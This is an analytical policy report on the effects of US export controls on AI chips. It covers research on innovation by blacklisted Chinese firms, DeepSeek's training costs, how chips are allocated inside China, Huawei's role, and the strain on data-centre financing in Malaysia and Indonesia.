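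Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found the opposite effect on patents. In their study of publicly traded companies, blacklisting increased both patent applications and research. The increase came mainly from firms with stronger competition or higher production costs, as Hicks's theory would predict. They treat blacklisting as an outside shock because firms could hardly foresee it, but US officials did not choose their targets at random.

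Hayakawa and Yang matched blacklisted firms with similar ones and found no significant change in R&D spending. Government subsidies to the blacklisted firms rose by about 23 percent. Firms whose licences officials would refuse by default received more subsidies, while those whose licences would be judged case by case built up their inventories. Either subsidies or inventories could keep research going for a while. The study covers only about a year after blacklisting, so it would miss a slow decline or a late breakthrough.

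*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) does not measure innovation, but it shows how much money firms had left to pay for it. It estimates that blacklisting cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent, with no significant change in solvency. Only 149 of the 1,227 blacklisted firms had enough data, including at least three years of accounts after blacklisting, so any that closed quickly are missing.

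| Study | Restriction | Firms and period | Effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 product groups, from 2007 | About 10,000 importers, 2000–2013 | Patents up 41%; R&D up 49%, less certain |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Firms blacklisted 2013–2019 | Patents down 10%, or 14% weighted by quality |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | Publicly traded firms, 2017–2022 | Patents and R&D up |
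| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | Publicly traded manufacturers and IT firms, 2015–2022 | No significant change in R&D |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 149 blacklisted firms, public and private, 2012–2024 | Not measured; revenue down 58% |

### Why the results differ

The 2007 rule restricted products, whereas the Entity List restricts firms. A control on a product affects every buyer in the country, so a Chinese company that develops a substitute can sell it to all of them. When BIS blacklists a single firm, its competitors can still buy the American product, and that firm may be the only buyer for a substitute. Blacklisting also drives away research partners, which a licence requirement for lathes does not do. The 2007 rule therefore gave firms more reason to invent than blacklisting does, and took away less of what they needed to do it.

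The two studies also covered different kinds of firms. Only 12 percent of the importers in the 2007 study had any patent applications in a typical year before the rule, so many of them were starting from almost nothing. The World Bank researchers studied firms that already patented regularly, often with Americans. Their finding that firms without American partners did not suffer is compatible with the 2007 results, but an average across all firms would not show this.

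Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure innovation. Several studies use R&D as a share of a firm's assets or revenue, which rises if the firm shrinks while its research spending stays the same. For example, if a company spends $10 million a year on research and its revenue falls by 58 percent, from $100 million to $42 million, research rises from 10 percent of revenue to 24 percent. Hayakawa and Yang suspect that shrinking assets explain some of the increases reported in earlier studies. They estimate that assets fell by about 6 percent in their matched comparison, but they found no significant fall with their other two methods. A 6 percent fall would distort the measure only slightly, raising an R&D share of 5 percent to about 5.3 percent.

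Patents have the opposite weakness, because a firm can file more of them without making anything better. Weighting them by later citations helps, but a cited patent may still describe a machine that nobody can manufacture cheaply. None of the five studies measures the result that matters most for export controls, which is whether a Chinese product came to match the American one it replaced.

Subsidies make it harder to tell how much a restriction changes a firm's innovation. Research paid for by a Chinese government subsidy is an indirect effect of the US restriction if Beijing gave the money because the firm was blacklisted, but not if it had already planned to. Either way, scarcity alone accounts for less than the total increase in research, and the money could have paid for research elsewhere. An analyst who credits the restriction with new patents should also count the cost of the subsidy.

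How easily a firm can replace what it has lost probably matters as much as any of these factors. A firm that can switch to a Japanese component loses little and has little reason to invent its own. A firm that needs a part nobody in China can make has a strong reason to invent it but may not be able to. Being cut off should therefore spur the most innovation when a replacement is difficult to develop but still within the firm's ability. The World Bank finding that firms near the frontier lost less fits this pattern.

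### What carries over to AI chips

The 41 percent and 361 percent figures are a poor guide to Huawei's case, because the 2007 rule was American and Chinese manufacturers who wanted to make the controlled goods could still buy many of the tools and parts they needed from other countries. With AI chips, the United States and its allies also restrict the equipment and memory needed to make a substitute. Huawei has a very strong incentive to invent, but the factories that make its chips cannot buy the best machines.

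Better designs can compensate for only some of this. Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's. If an invention made every Huawei chip 50 percent faster, the figure would still be under 6 percent. Narrowing the gap substantially would take inventions in lithography and memory manufacturing, where new entrants have usually needed many years and extensive trial production.

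Chinese equipment makers are the closest match for the suppliers in the 2007 study. The controls have removed their strongest foreign competitors from part of the market, and their customers can no longer wait for a better American or Dutch machine. More patents from these firms would be consistent with that study. An analyst should also check whether their machines are in regular use, what share of the chips made on them work, and whether customers would still buy the machines if imports resumed.

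The incentives are also much larger than in 2007. Every large Chinese technology company wants AI chips, and the government has made self-sufficiency a priority, so the response could be bigger and better funded than any in these studies. It could also take longer to appear. In the 2007 study, the increase in innovation grew over several years, and the same interval starting in October 2022 would end in 2028 or later.

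AI developers need chips for experiments as well as for the products they sell, so a shortage hampers their research more than a missing lathe would hamper a manufacturer's. But their engineers can improve software without foreign machine tools, so scarcity is more likely to produce quick results in training methods than in chipmaking.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek's models are the best-known example of such results. The Chinese company released V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, which it built by training V3 further to reason through problems. According to V3's technical report, the model's final training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of R1's training at $294,000.

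The $5.6 million covers only the last step of the project. It excludes earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, so comparing it with the total budgets of American laboratories, as some people did, is misleading.

V3 saves computing power mainly by activating only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each fragment of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each fragment, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the United States once required developers to report a training run.

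There is good evidence that export controls influenced some of DeepSeek's engineering. Nvidia slowed the connections between its H800 chips to comply with the October 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers have said they avoided one common way of dividing a model among chips during training because those connections were too slow. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

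But the H800 is about as fast as the H100 at the calculations used to train AI. The rule had slowed the connections between DeepSeek's chips, and the company could buy H800s legally until October 2023. Its parent, an investment fund, had also acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the controls began. V3 is evidence of what good engineers can do with thousands of slightly impaired American chips. It is much weaker evidence of what they could do without American chips, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei chips is more relevant to that question.

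Sorting V3's methods the way Liu and colleagues sorted patents helps separate the causes. The work on communication relates directly to the restriction. Activating only part of a model does not, since researchers at Google and elsewhere had done this for years. Neither does training with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 also supports. Both of these methods save money for any developer, so DeepSeek would have had reason to use them even with unlimited access to chips.

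Developers elsewhere were also cutting costs. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. He said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train nine to twelve months earlier, and that the cost of a given capability was falling by about three-quarters a year. At that rate, a $30 million model would cost about $7.5 million a year later, not far from DeepSeek's figure. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement.

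DeepSeek looks far more unusual when compared with Meta. Meta used about 31 million hours of H100 time to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released five months before V3. That is eleven times as many hours as V3 took, yet V3 matched or beat the Llama model on many tests. But Meta chose a simpler design that uses every parameter for every fragment of text, so the difference reflects Meta's choices as well as DeepSeek's skill. Neither comparison shows how efficient V3 would have been if its engineers had trained it on H100s.

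A restriction would backfire if scarcity led developers to improve efficiency by more than enough to make up for the lost computing power. As a rough example, if the efficiency of AI training would triple each year anyway and a restriction removes 24 percent of a country's computing power, its developers would need efficiency to rise by a factor of about 3.9 instead of 3 to be no worse off after one year. To be no worse off after two years, they would need a factor of about 3.4 each year. A modest but lasting improvement in research could therefore outweigh a one-time loss of computing power, but not a loss that keeps growing.

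Even if a country's firms innovate more after being cut off, the country would not necessarily gain on its rival. DeepSeek published most of V3's methods, and American developers could use them on many more chips. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model helps both sides in proportion to how much they have. Scarcity narrows the gap only to the extent that developers keep their discoveries private or make discoveries that mainly help those short of chips.

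## Which firms gain inside the restricted country

When a country has too few chips for its developers, how the chips are allocated largely decides which firms gain. Sellers can raise the price until enough buyers drop out, suppliers may serve customers with long contracts first, or officials may decide who gets chips. If new supplies stop altogether, firms have to rely on the chips they already own.

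High prices favour firms with plenty of cash or a very profitable use for the chips, which are not always the largest firms. A start-up that has just raised money may outbid a giant that only wants to improve its advertising slightly. A halt in new supplies favours firms that bought early. Long contracts usually favour established firms, because data centre operators trust them to keep paying for five years. Official allocation favours firms whose plans fit the government's aims, which could in principle include start-ups.

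Suppose a large company owns 100,000 chips at home and rents 50,000 abroad, while a start-up owns 2,000 and rents 18,000. If both lose their rentals, the company loses a third of its computing power and the start-up loses 90 percent. The start-up's share of their combined total falls from 12 percent to 2 percent, although the company lost almost three times as many chips. The start-up could then rent chips from the company, but the company is its rival and would set the price and could end the lease.

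### Why owning chips matters more than size

Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best in the competition for domestic computing power in China, because they invested early in data centres and hardware there. He told The Straits Times that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable, since they would need to rent computing power from their rivals.

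Moonshot's situation supports this forecast. The company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to a person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas capacity. The same person said capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

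Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China's AI capabilities* mentions that Alibaba could rent computing power to Moonshot and is also one of its investors. Alibaba would therefore profit from both the rent and Moonshot's success. But Alibaba also develops its own Qwen models, and in a shortage it could keep the best chips for them.

The large companies also have a lot to lose. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have provided roughly as much computing power as Chinese companies already rent abroad. The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Alibaba and Moonshot rely more heavily than other developers on Nvidia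 chips overseas.

Designing their own chips gives these companies limited protection, because they still need another company to manufacture them. Before November 2026, TSMC could check for itself whether certain Chinese designs fell outside the US controls. The new rule ended that procedure. TSMC has since halted affected orders for chips made with its more advanced processes (16 nanometres and below) unless the customer gets a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*.

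Accounts differ on which customers have lost deliveries. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, names ByteDance and Baidu among them. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* also cites the Financial Times, but says the newspaper's report did not establish that shipments to either company had stopped. If Baidu's shipments have stopped, the company would probably have to redesign its chips for a Chinese factory and then wait for production capacity there.

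Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia in November 2025, according to Forbes Ukraine's *Китайські Alibaba та ByteDance тренують ШІ-моделі за кордоном, щоб отримати чипи Nvidia*, which relayed a Financial Times report. The same article reports that DeepSeek, a start-up, trains its models in China, thanks partly to its early stock of Nvidia chips. Whether a firm already owns chips in China is therefore a better guide to its immediate losses than its size is. Size will matter more over time, because every firm eventually needs newer chips and large companies can spend more on them.

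### How scarce Chinese chips are

Ho's estimate that SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity is close to the company's own figure of 97.3 percent for the third quarter of 2026, reported in The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Both figures are weak evidence of a shortage of AI chips in particular, because the great majority of SMIC's output is older types of chip, as Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, points out in UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元*.

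Buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, which is better evidence, and these waits may not shorten soon. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expects a severe shortage of manufacturing capacity in 2027 that will last until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*.

Price is a barrier for some developers, but the leading start-ups probably have more trouble finding enough systems to buy. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 chips, costs about US$8 million. An analyst told The Straits Times that this puts it out of reach of smaller firms, which is surely true of a new start-up or a university laboratory. But the lease that Moonshot abandoned in Indonesia was worth $150 million, enough to buy 18 of these systems, with almost 7,000 chips in total.

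A server with eight Nvidia H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about US$900,000) on China's unofficial market by the end of October 2026, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, according to one person cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At that price, 1,000 chips would cost about US$113 million.

### Import approvals as a form of allocation

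Chinese firms need approval from both the US and Chinese governments to import H200s. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. American licensing therefore helps determine which Chinese firms gain an advantage, even before Beijing decides which imports to approve.

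Beijing's control over purchases began informally. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator told ByteDance and Alibaba to suspend new orders for Nvidia's H20 chip. When President Trump agreed that December to allow sales of the more powerful H200, Chinese officials considered making buyers explain why domestic chips would not meet their needs. Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení* reports both points, citing the Financial Times.

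Officials also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and how they would use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported a proposal that would have required firms to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200.

In July 2026, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to CNA. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted firms to favour Chinese processors for running finished models.

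Several large internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong. Beijing had yet to approve large imports, though it had not banned them. In November Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, so Beijing's approval might now release only the chips already in Hong Kong.

A company with a permit could save about $750 million on 10,000 H200 chips. The 1,250 eight-chip servers needed to hold them would cost about $1.1 billion at the unofficial price of October 2026. The company would spend about $375 million if it paid only what unofficial sellers charged a year earlier. The real saving may be smaller, since this lower price is a guess at what a permit holder would pay, and few firms would buy 10,000 chips at the unofficial price.

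Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek appear repeatedly in the reports about permits, though journalists could easily miss a small permit for a less famous company. Even so, a rule that ties imports to purchases of Chinese chips would favour large buyers, which can use the Chinese chips in their existing services. A start-up that needs 2,000 H200s for one training run may have no use for another 2,000 processors that its software doesn't support.

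Beijing's decisions cause part of this advantage, because a permit would be less valuable if Beijing admitted all 600,000 chips. The US controls probably influenced those decisions. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, according to Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a US House committee. Beijing's pressure to avoid Nvidia's chips grew after Washington showed it could cut them off.

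### Who receives public money

China has subsidised data centres that use Chinese chips, according to the Financial Times report. Because the subsidy depends on which chips a data centre uses, a private company can receive it as easily as a state-owned one. But the money goes to the data centre's owner, so a start-up that rents computing power benefits only if the owner passes on some of the saving.

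Several Chinese cities have offered computing vouchers, which pay part of a start-up's bill at a data centre. Vouchers help start-ups compete with richer customers but do not increase the supply of chips. Suppose a city has a fixed number of chips for rent at $2 an hour and gives start-ups a $1 voucher for each hour. Start-ups would bid up the price, perhaps close to $3, and the data centres would collect most of the subsidy. Start-ups would gain only the chips that other customers gave up because of the higher price.

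Public computing centres can avoid this problem by reserving capacity for start-ups and universities at a fixed price. They also create demand for Chinese chips. Wuhan opened a centre built on Huawei's chips in 2021, before the United States restricted AI chips, so not all such centres are a response to those controls.

The state has supported chip manufacturing for even longer. Tung calculates from SMIC's accounts that the company recorded about $2.72 billion in government subsidies between 2018 and 2025, equal to 49 percent of its operating profit. The annual amount tripled, from $157 million to $473 million. SMIC's revenue grew almost as fast, so subsidies rose only slightly as a share of revenue, to about 5.1 percent in 2025. These figures exclude tax breaks and state funds' investments in SMIC's new factories. One of those funds invested another $558 million in the first half of 2026.

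The state has also invested in DeepSeek. The company had relied on its founder's hedge fund, but in 2026 it sought outside money partly to pay for computing capacity, according to Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026). It raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that outside investors, including Tencent, had to invest through a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and received no voting rights. The only exception was China's state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights.

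Liang contributed about 20 billion yuan, and the state fund's vote does not give it control. Still, the high cost of computing power led a private company to accept a state shareholder. State-backed institutions also took part in a funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. American developers have also needed huge investments, so DeepSeek would probably have sought outside money even without export controls, but the controls may have affected how much it needed and how useful a state investor would be.

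### Huawei's special position

Huawei sells the most powerful Chinese AI chips and competes with some of its customers in cloud computing. It has installed many of the chips in a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Hindustan Times. It also coordinates a network of Chinese chip factories and equipment makers, Chan told the committee. A developer may therefore depend on Huawei for chips, rented computing power and engineering help.

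Huawei is trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC. It planned to move part of its AI chip production to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chip manufacturer, according to people cited in Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026). SiCarrier, an equipment maker that Huawei backs, had supported Hua Hong's work on more advanced chips. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered several American companies to stop sending certain tools to two Hua Hong sites. The order could delay Huawei's second source of chips and so prolong the competition for SMIC's production capacity.

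The export controls help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. The economist Haishi Li told Pak, in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that Chinese chipmakers now have the whole home market, which Li called "great news" for them. But Huawei has domestic rivals. Chinese makers had 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei accounted for only about half of that. Cambricon, another designer, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, compared with about 750,000 of Huawei's latest model.

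Nvidia's departure could make the chip market less concentrated. Nvidia had 55 percent of sales in 2025 and Huawei about 20.5 percent. If five firms shared the rest equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration was about 3,570. If Nvidia leaves and the others keep their relative shares, Huawei's share rises to about 46 percent and the index falls to about 2,670.

Huawei's position looks much stronger when measured by computing power instead of sales. It accounted for 78 percent of the domestic total in ChinaTalk's April 2026 count. The sales and computing power figures cover different periods, but computing power better indicates which supplier a developer of large models would need.

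### What DeepSeek's V5 could show

Reports differ on how far DeepSeek has got in training V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily described the training as a plan on 3 November 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects the partnership to reach full training in 2027. The Wall Street Journal later reported that training was already under way. DeepSeek may have started with trials and left the main run for 2027. None of these reports shows that the main run has succeeded.

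Huawei's chips have done smaller jobs for DeepSeek's models. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports that Huawei said its chips handled part of the training of V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. In June, Shenzhen's government claimed that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model that already has its basic abilities, and usually takes far less computing power than the initial training. Huawei is based in Shenzhen, so both claims come from parties with an interest in the company's success.

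Huawei keeps a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters, Forbes Ukraine reported. If V5 succeeds, DeepSeek will have a head start in using chips that the United States cannot directly withhold. Huawei may gain even more, because the software and experience from the project could persuade other developers to buy its chips. Those developers would then depend more on a company that Beijing favours, whether or not the state invested in them or approved their plans. Huawei could favour one developer over another by delivering chips to it earlier or sending it better engineers.

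### Is innovation moving into state-sanctioned firms?

A state-sanctioned firm is one whose access to computing power depends on a government's licence, approval, allocation or ownership. Critics who warn that export controls concentrate innovation in such firms may mean any of these arrangements. A firm that depends on Huawei has a looser tie to the state, since Huawei can favour a customer without an official decision. The three developers below differ considerably on these points.

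| Developer | Investors | Approval for H200s | Use of Huawei's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder, private investors and a state fund with votes | Told it could buy a limited number | Part of V4's training; V5 reported |
| Alibaba | Publicly traded | Told it could buy a limited number | Also designs its own chips |
| Moonshot | Investors include Alibaba | Not named in the reports about permits | Planned to approach Chinese chipmakers |

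If "state-sanctioned" means state-owned, the claim fits chip manufacturing much better than model development. State funds own parts of SMIC's new factories, while private or publicly traded companies build China's leading models. If it means needing official approval, almost every developer that wants H200s qualifies. The claim is then true by definition and doesn't show whether approved firms are pulling ahead.

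The record of private start-ups is the strongest evidence against the claim. Moonshot's Kimi K2 went to the top of global rankings in July 2025, almost three years after the first controls on AI chips, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek became something like a national champion that year, but official favour evidently did not prevent competition. Moonshot had the best Chinese model in late November, and domestic rivals had erased DeepSeek's lead by April 2026.

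However, Moonshot did this while it could rent chips abroad, which the November rule restricts, so its success up to 2026 is much weaker evidence about 2027. Even in 2025, users complained that Kimi K2 was slow because Moonshot had too few chips. In a longer shortage, start-ups might still develop good models but lose customers to companies with more computing power.

Beijing also favoured particular companies before the controls. In 2017 it chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the voice-recognition company iFlytek to lead national AI platforms. It had already set out ambitious plans for the chip industry in 2014. Chan argues that the US actions against Huawei, followed by the controls of 2022 and 2023, greatly accelerated the push for self-sufficiency in chips. The argument is plausible, but it concerns chipmaking and does not show that innovation in AI models moved to favoured firms.

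The evidence so far indicates that US controls and Beijing's response have made official approval more valuable to developers, and that Huawei has become harder to avoid. But there is little sign yet that developers without official favour have stopped producing China's best models.

### Data that would decide the question

The most useful data would show how much computing power each Chinese developer used for training each quarter from early 2026 to the end of 2027. The data would also need to separate the chips a developer owns from those it rents, and include the owner of the rented chips. If Moonshot kept using 20,000 chips but moved from Malaysian data centres to Alibaba's, its share of computing power would stay the same, but it would become less independent.

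Import records should cover both the firms that received H200s and those that applied but did not get them. If approved firms release better models in 2027, that may be because Beijing approved developers that were already ahead. Researchers should therefore compare approved firms with rejected applicants that had similar models and similar numbers of chips beforehand.

Funding data should show voting rights and any conditions on which chips a company must use. A state fund with 2 percent of the shares and a veto over chip purchases could have more influence over a company than one with 20 percent and no power over its decisions. It would also help to know whether private investors began to avoid start-ups without assured access to computing power after November 2026, since that would give officials influence over funding even where the state invested nothing.

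Start-up exits should include companies that survive but stop training their own large models. Some would stop anyway because training has become so expensive, so the total number of exits is weak evidence of the rule's effect. Suppose ten start-ups trained mainly on rented foreign chips and ten similar ones owned their chips. If five of the renters and two of the owners stop by the end of 2027, the rule might explain three of the seven exits. If both groups stop at the same rate, rising costs or stronger competition would be a more likely cause.

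## What happens to countries caught in between

The lease Moonshot gave up was for chips in Indonesia, a country the United States was not trying to hold back. For four years the controls on China had brought customers, loans and construction to Indonesia and its neighbours. The November 2026 rule on remote access put much of that business in doubt.

### From barred chips to a building boom

NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* describes how loans helped build the rental trade that grew in South-East Asia once Chinese companies could no longer import Nvidia's best chips. Banks first lent for the buildings and only recently began to finance the chips, which they consider riskier. Total lending to data-centre companies in Asia and the Pacific has risen from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion.

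Malaysia benefited most from this. In March 2025 its southern state of Johor, next to Singapore, had about 30 data-centre projects finished or under construction and 20 awaiting approval, according to Lindberg's *AI advancements turn Asian data centres into magnets for loan deals*. That September, Malaysia had more than two-thirds of the capacity under construction in South-East Asia's five main growth markets, according to Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia’s Move to Slow Data Centre Growth*. By November 2026 the government had approved 117 data centres.

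Export controls were only one cause of Malaysia's boom. Land and electricity were cheap there, Singapore was expensive, and American companies wanted capacity too. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion across all industries, compared with about RM38 billion from China. Malaysia would probably still have had a boom without the controls, though a smaller one.

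It is hard to say how much of Johor's data center industry depends on Chinese tenants. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90 percent of the state's computing capacity. DayOne, a data center operator, earns 69 percent of its revenue from one customer. A source familiar with the company said that TikTok accounts for less than 40 percent of its booked capacity and uses it for ordinary processors. Shares of revenue and bookings can differ widely because bookings include sites that earn nothing yet. DayOne was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so people close to it had a reason to play down its Chinese business.

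### Loans and servers on hold

Aolani, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, wanted to borrow $480 million to buy Nvidia hardware for a Malaysian data centre that ByteDance would use. Its supplier now needs the destination licence and may also need the data-centre licence. The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* reports that bankers at five lenders discussed pulling out of the loan or not joining it, and that some called it dead. Aolani says it is working with regulators to go ahead in full compliance.

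Other borrowers had similar trouble. The table combines NDTV's cases with an Indonesian one from The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*.

| Borrower | Site | Expected user | Loan | Position after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Malaysia | ByteDance and others | $6.6 billion | Some lenders delaying |
| Zankore | Indonesia | Not named | Up to $3.1 billion | Signed but undrawn |
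| Aolani | Malaysia | ByteDance | $480 million | Paused |
| Digital Halo | Malaysia | Alibaba and others | $372 million | One bank declined |
| GMI Cloud | Thailand | Tencent | $300 million | At least one fund declined |

These loans come to about $10.9 billion, but the total overstates the damage because most of the lenders were asking questions and had not refused. Zankore's case is the most worrying for the region because lenders want to know whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia, even though Nvidia itself is developing the company with Nokia and the Indonesian telecoms operator Indosat.

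Nvidia's halt on server deliveries to the region was just as indiscriminate, since a buyer could lose its order even if it had no Chinese customers.

Moonshot wanted the Indonesian chips badly enough to agree to pay about half of the $150 million in advance (about $75 million), where 15 percent ($22.5 million) is typical, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). A large deposit protects the provider if the customer leaves, but it may not if the provider can't get the chips. The cluster of Nvidia B300s was not due to start operating until 2027, which made the deal easier to cancel than one for a site already in use.

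An operator that loses its main tenant still owes interest on its loans and payments for the electricity it reserved. Suppose it has borrowed $300 million at 8 percent and reserved 50 megawatts at $80 per megawatt-hour. It would owe $24 million a year in interest and $35 million for electricity, even if the building is empty. But many power contracts charge less than the full price for unused electricity. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators reserved more than they needed because the penalties were low. In mid-October, a month before the US rule, Malaysia's trade minister told Parliament that data centres would have to pay for contracted electricity whether they used it or not. The government meant to stop abuse, but the change also makes losing a tenant much more expensive.

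The same former manager, speaking anonymously, guessed that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia might never open. A Johor state minister expects delays but no widespread cancellations. Lending figures don't yet show a collapse. Asia-Pacific borrowers raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45 percent more than in all of 2025, though they raised most of it before the rule. S&P analysts expect lenders, having seen what the rule can do to projects abroad, to stay cautious even if Washington reverses it.

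### The American case that chips were leaking

US officials reply that South-East Asia had become a route around the controls. Their evidence concerns both moving chips into China, which US rules already prohibited, and renting chips to Chinese companies, which was often lawful until November 2026.

Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over the alleged sale of Nvidia chips through Malaysia to China, according to CNA's *Malaysia minister retracts remarks on Huawei AI deal amid US-China tech rivalry*. On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six related firms. US and Singapore authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies. These cases and the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records make it very likely that some chips were diverted, but they don't show how many.

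The largest single figure is mostly evidence of Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. Aivres, a subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, built about $3 billion worth of servers that went to data centres in South-East Asia, according to a New York Times report cited by Korea JoongAng Daily. Megaspeed and Aolani ran the data centres and rented computing power to Alibaba and ByteDance. If the servers are still there, they weren't smuggled into China, but Chinese companies still used them.

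"Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told reporters on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. He promised that trustworthy companies would keep their access to American technology. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status, as The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains.

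Sales figures are poor evidence of where chips ended up. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to CNA, but it also uses that subsidiary for some sales to Taiwan and China.

### Malaysia's disclosure rules

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that the country had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in breach of US rules. This is weak reassurance, because he told Parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" when he asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

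The government had already tried to control the trade by requiring permits for American AI chips from July 2025. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* describes permits for chips "entering or leaving" the country, while Asia Financial lists only exports, trans-shipments and transits, and notes that data centres could still import chips for use in Malaysia. Johari's complaint fits the narrower version, because a permit system for exports will not record a server that stays in Johor but is used by a customer in Beijing.

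Malaysia's new plan will require data centres to declare their electricity consumption and the number of US-controlled chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that they won't have to declare other chips. Many operators have promised their customers confidentiality, and some rent out only space and power, so they may not know who uses the machines. Malaysia is paying for this register, which US officials want, but it may come too late to help the first applicants for US licences. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, well after the February deadline for those licences.

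### What a host country gets

Data centres and cloud services made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion). Even so, the bank CIMB's worst case, which combines six months of disrupted operations with delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction, would reduce economic growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is about RM4 billion in an economy of roughly RM2 trillion.

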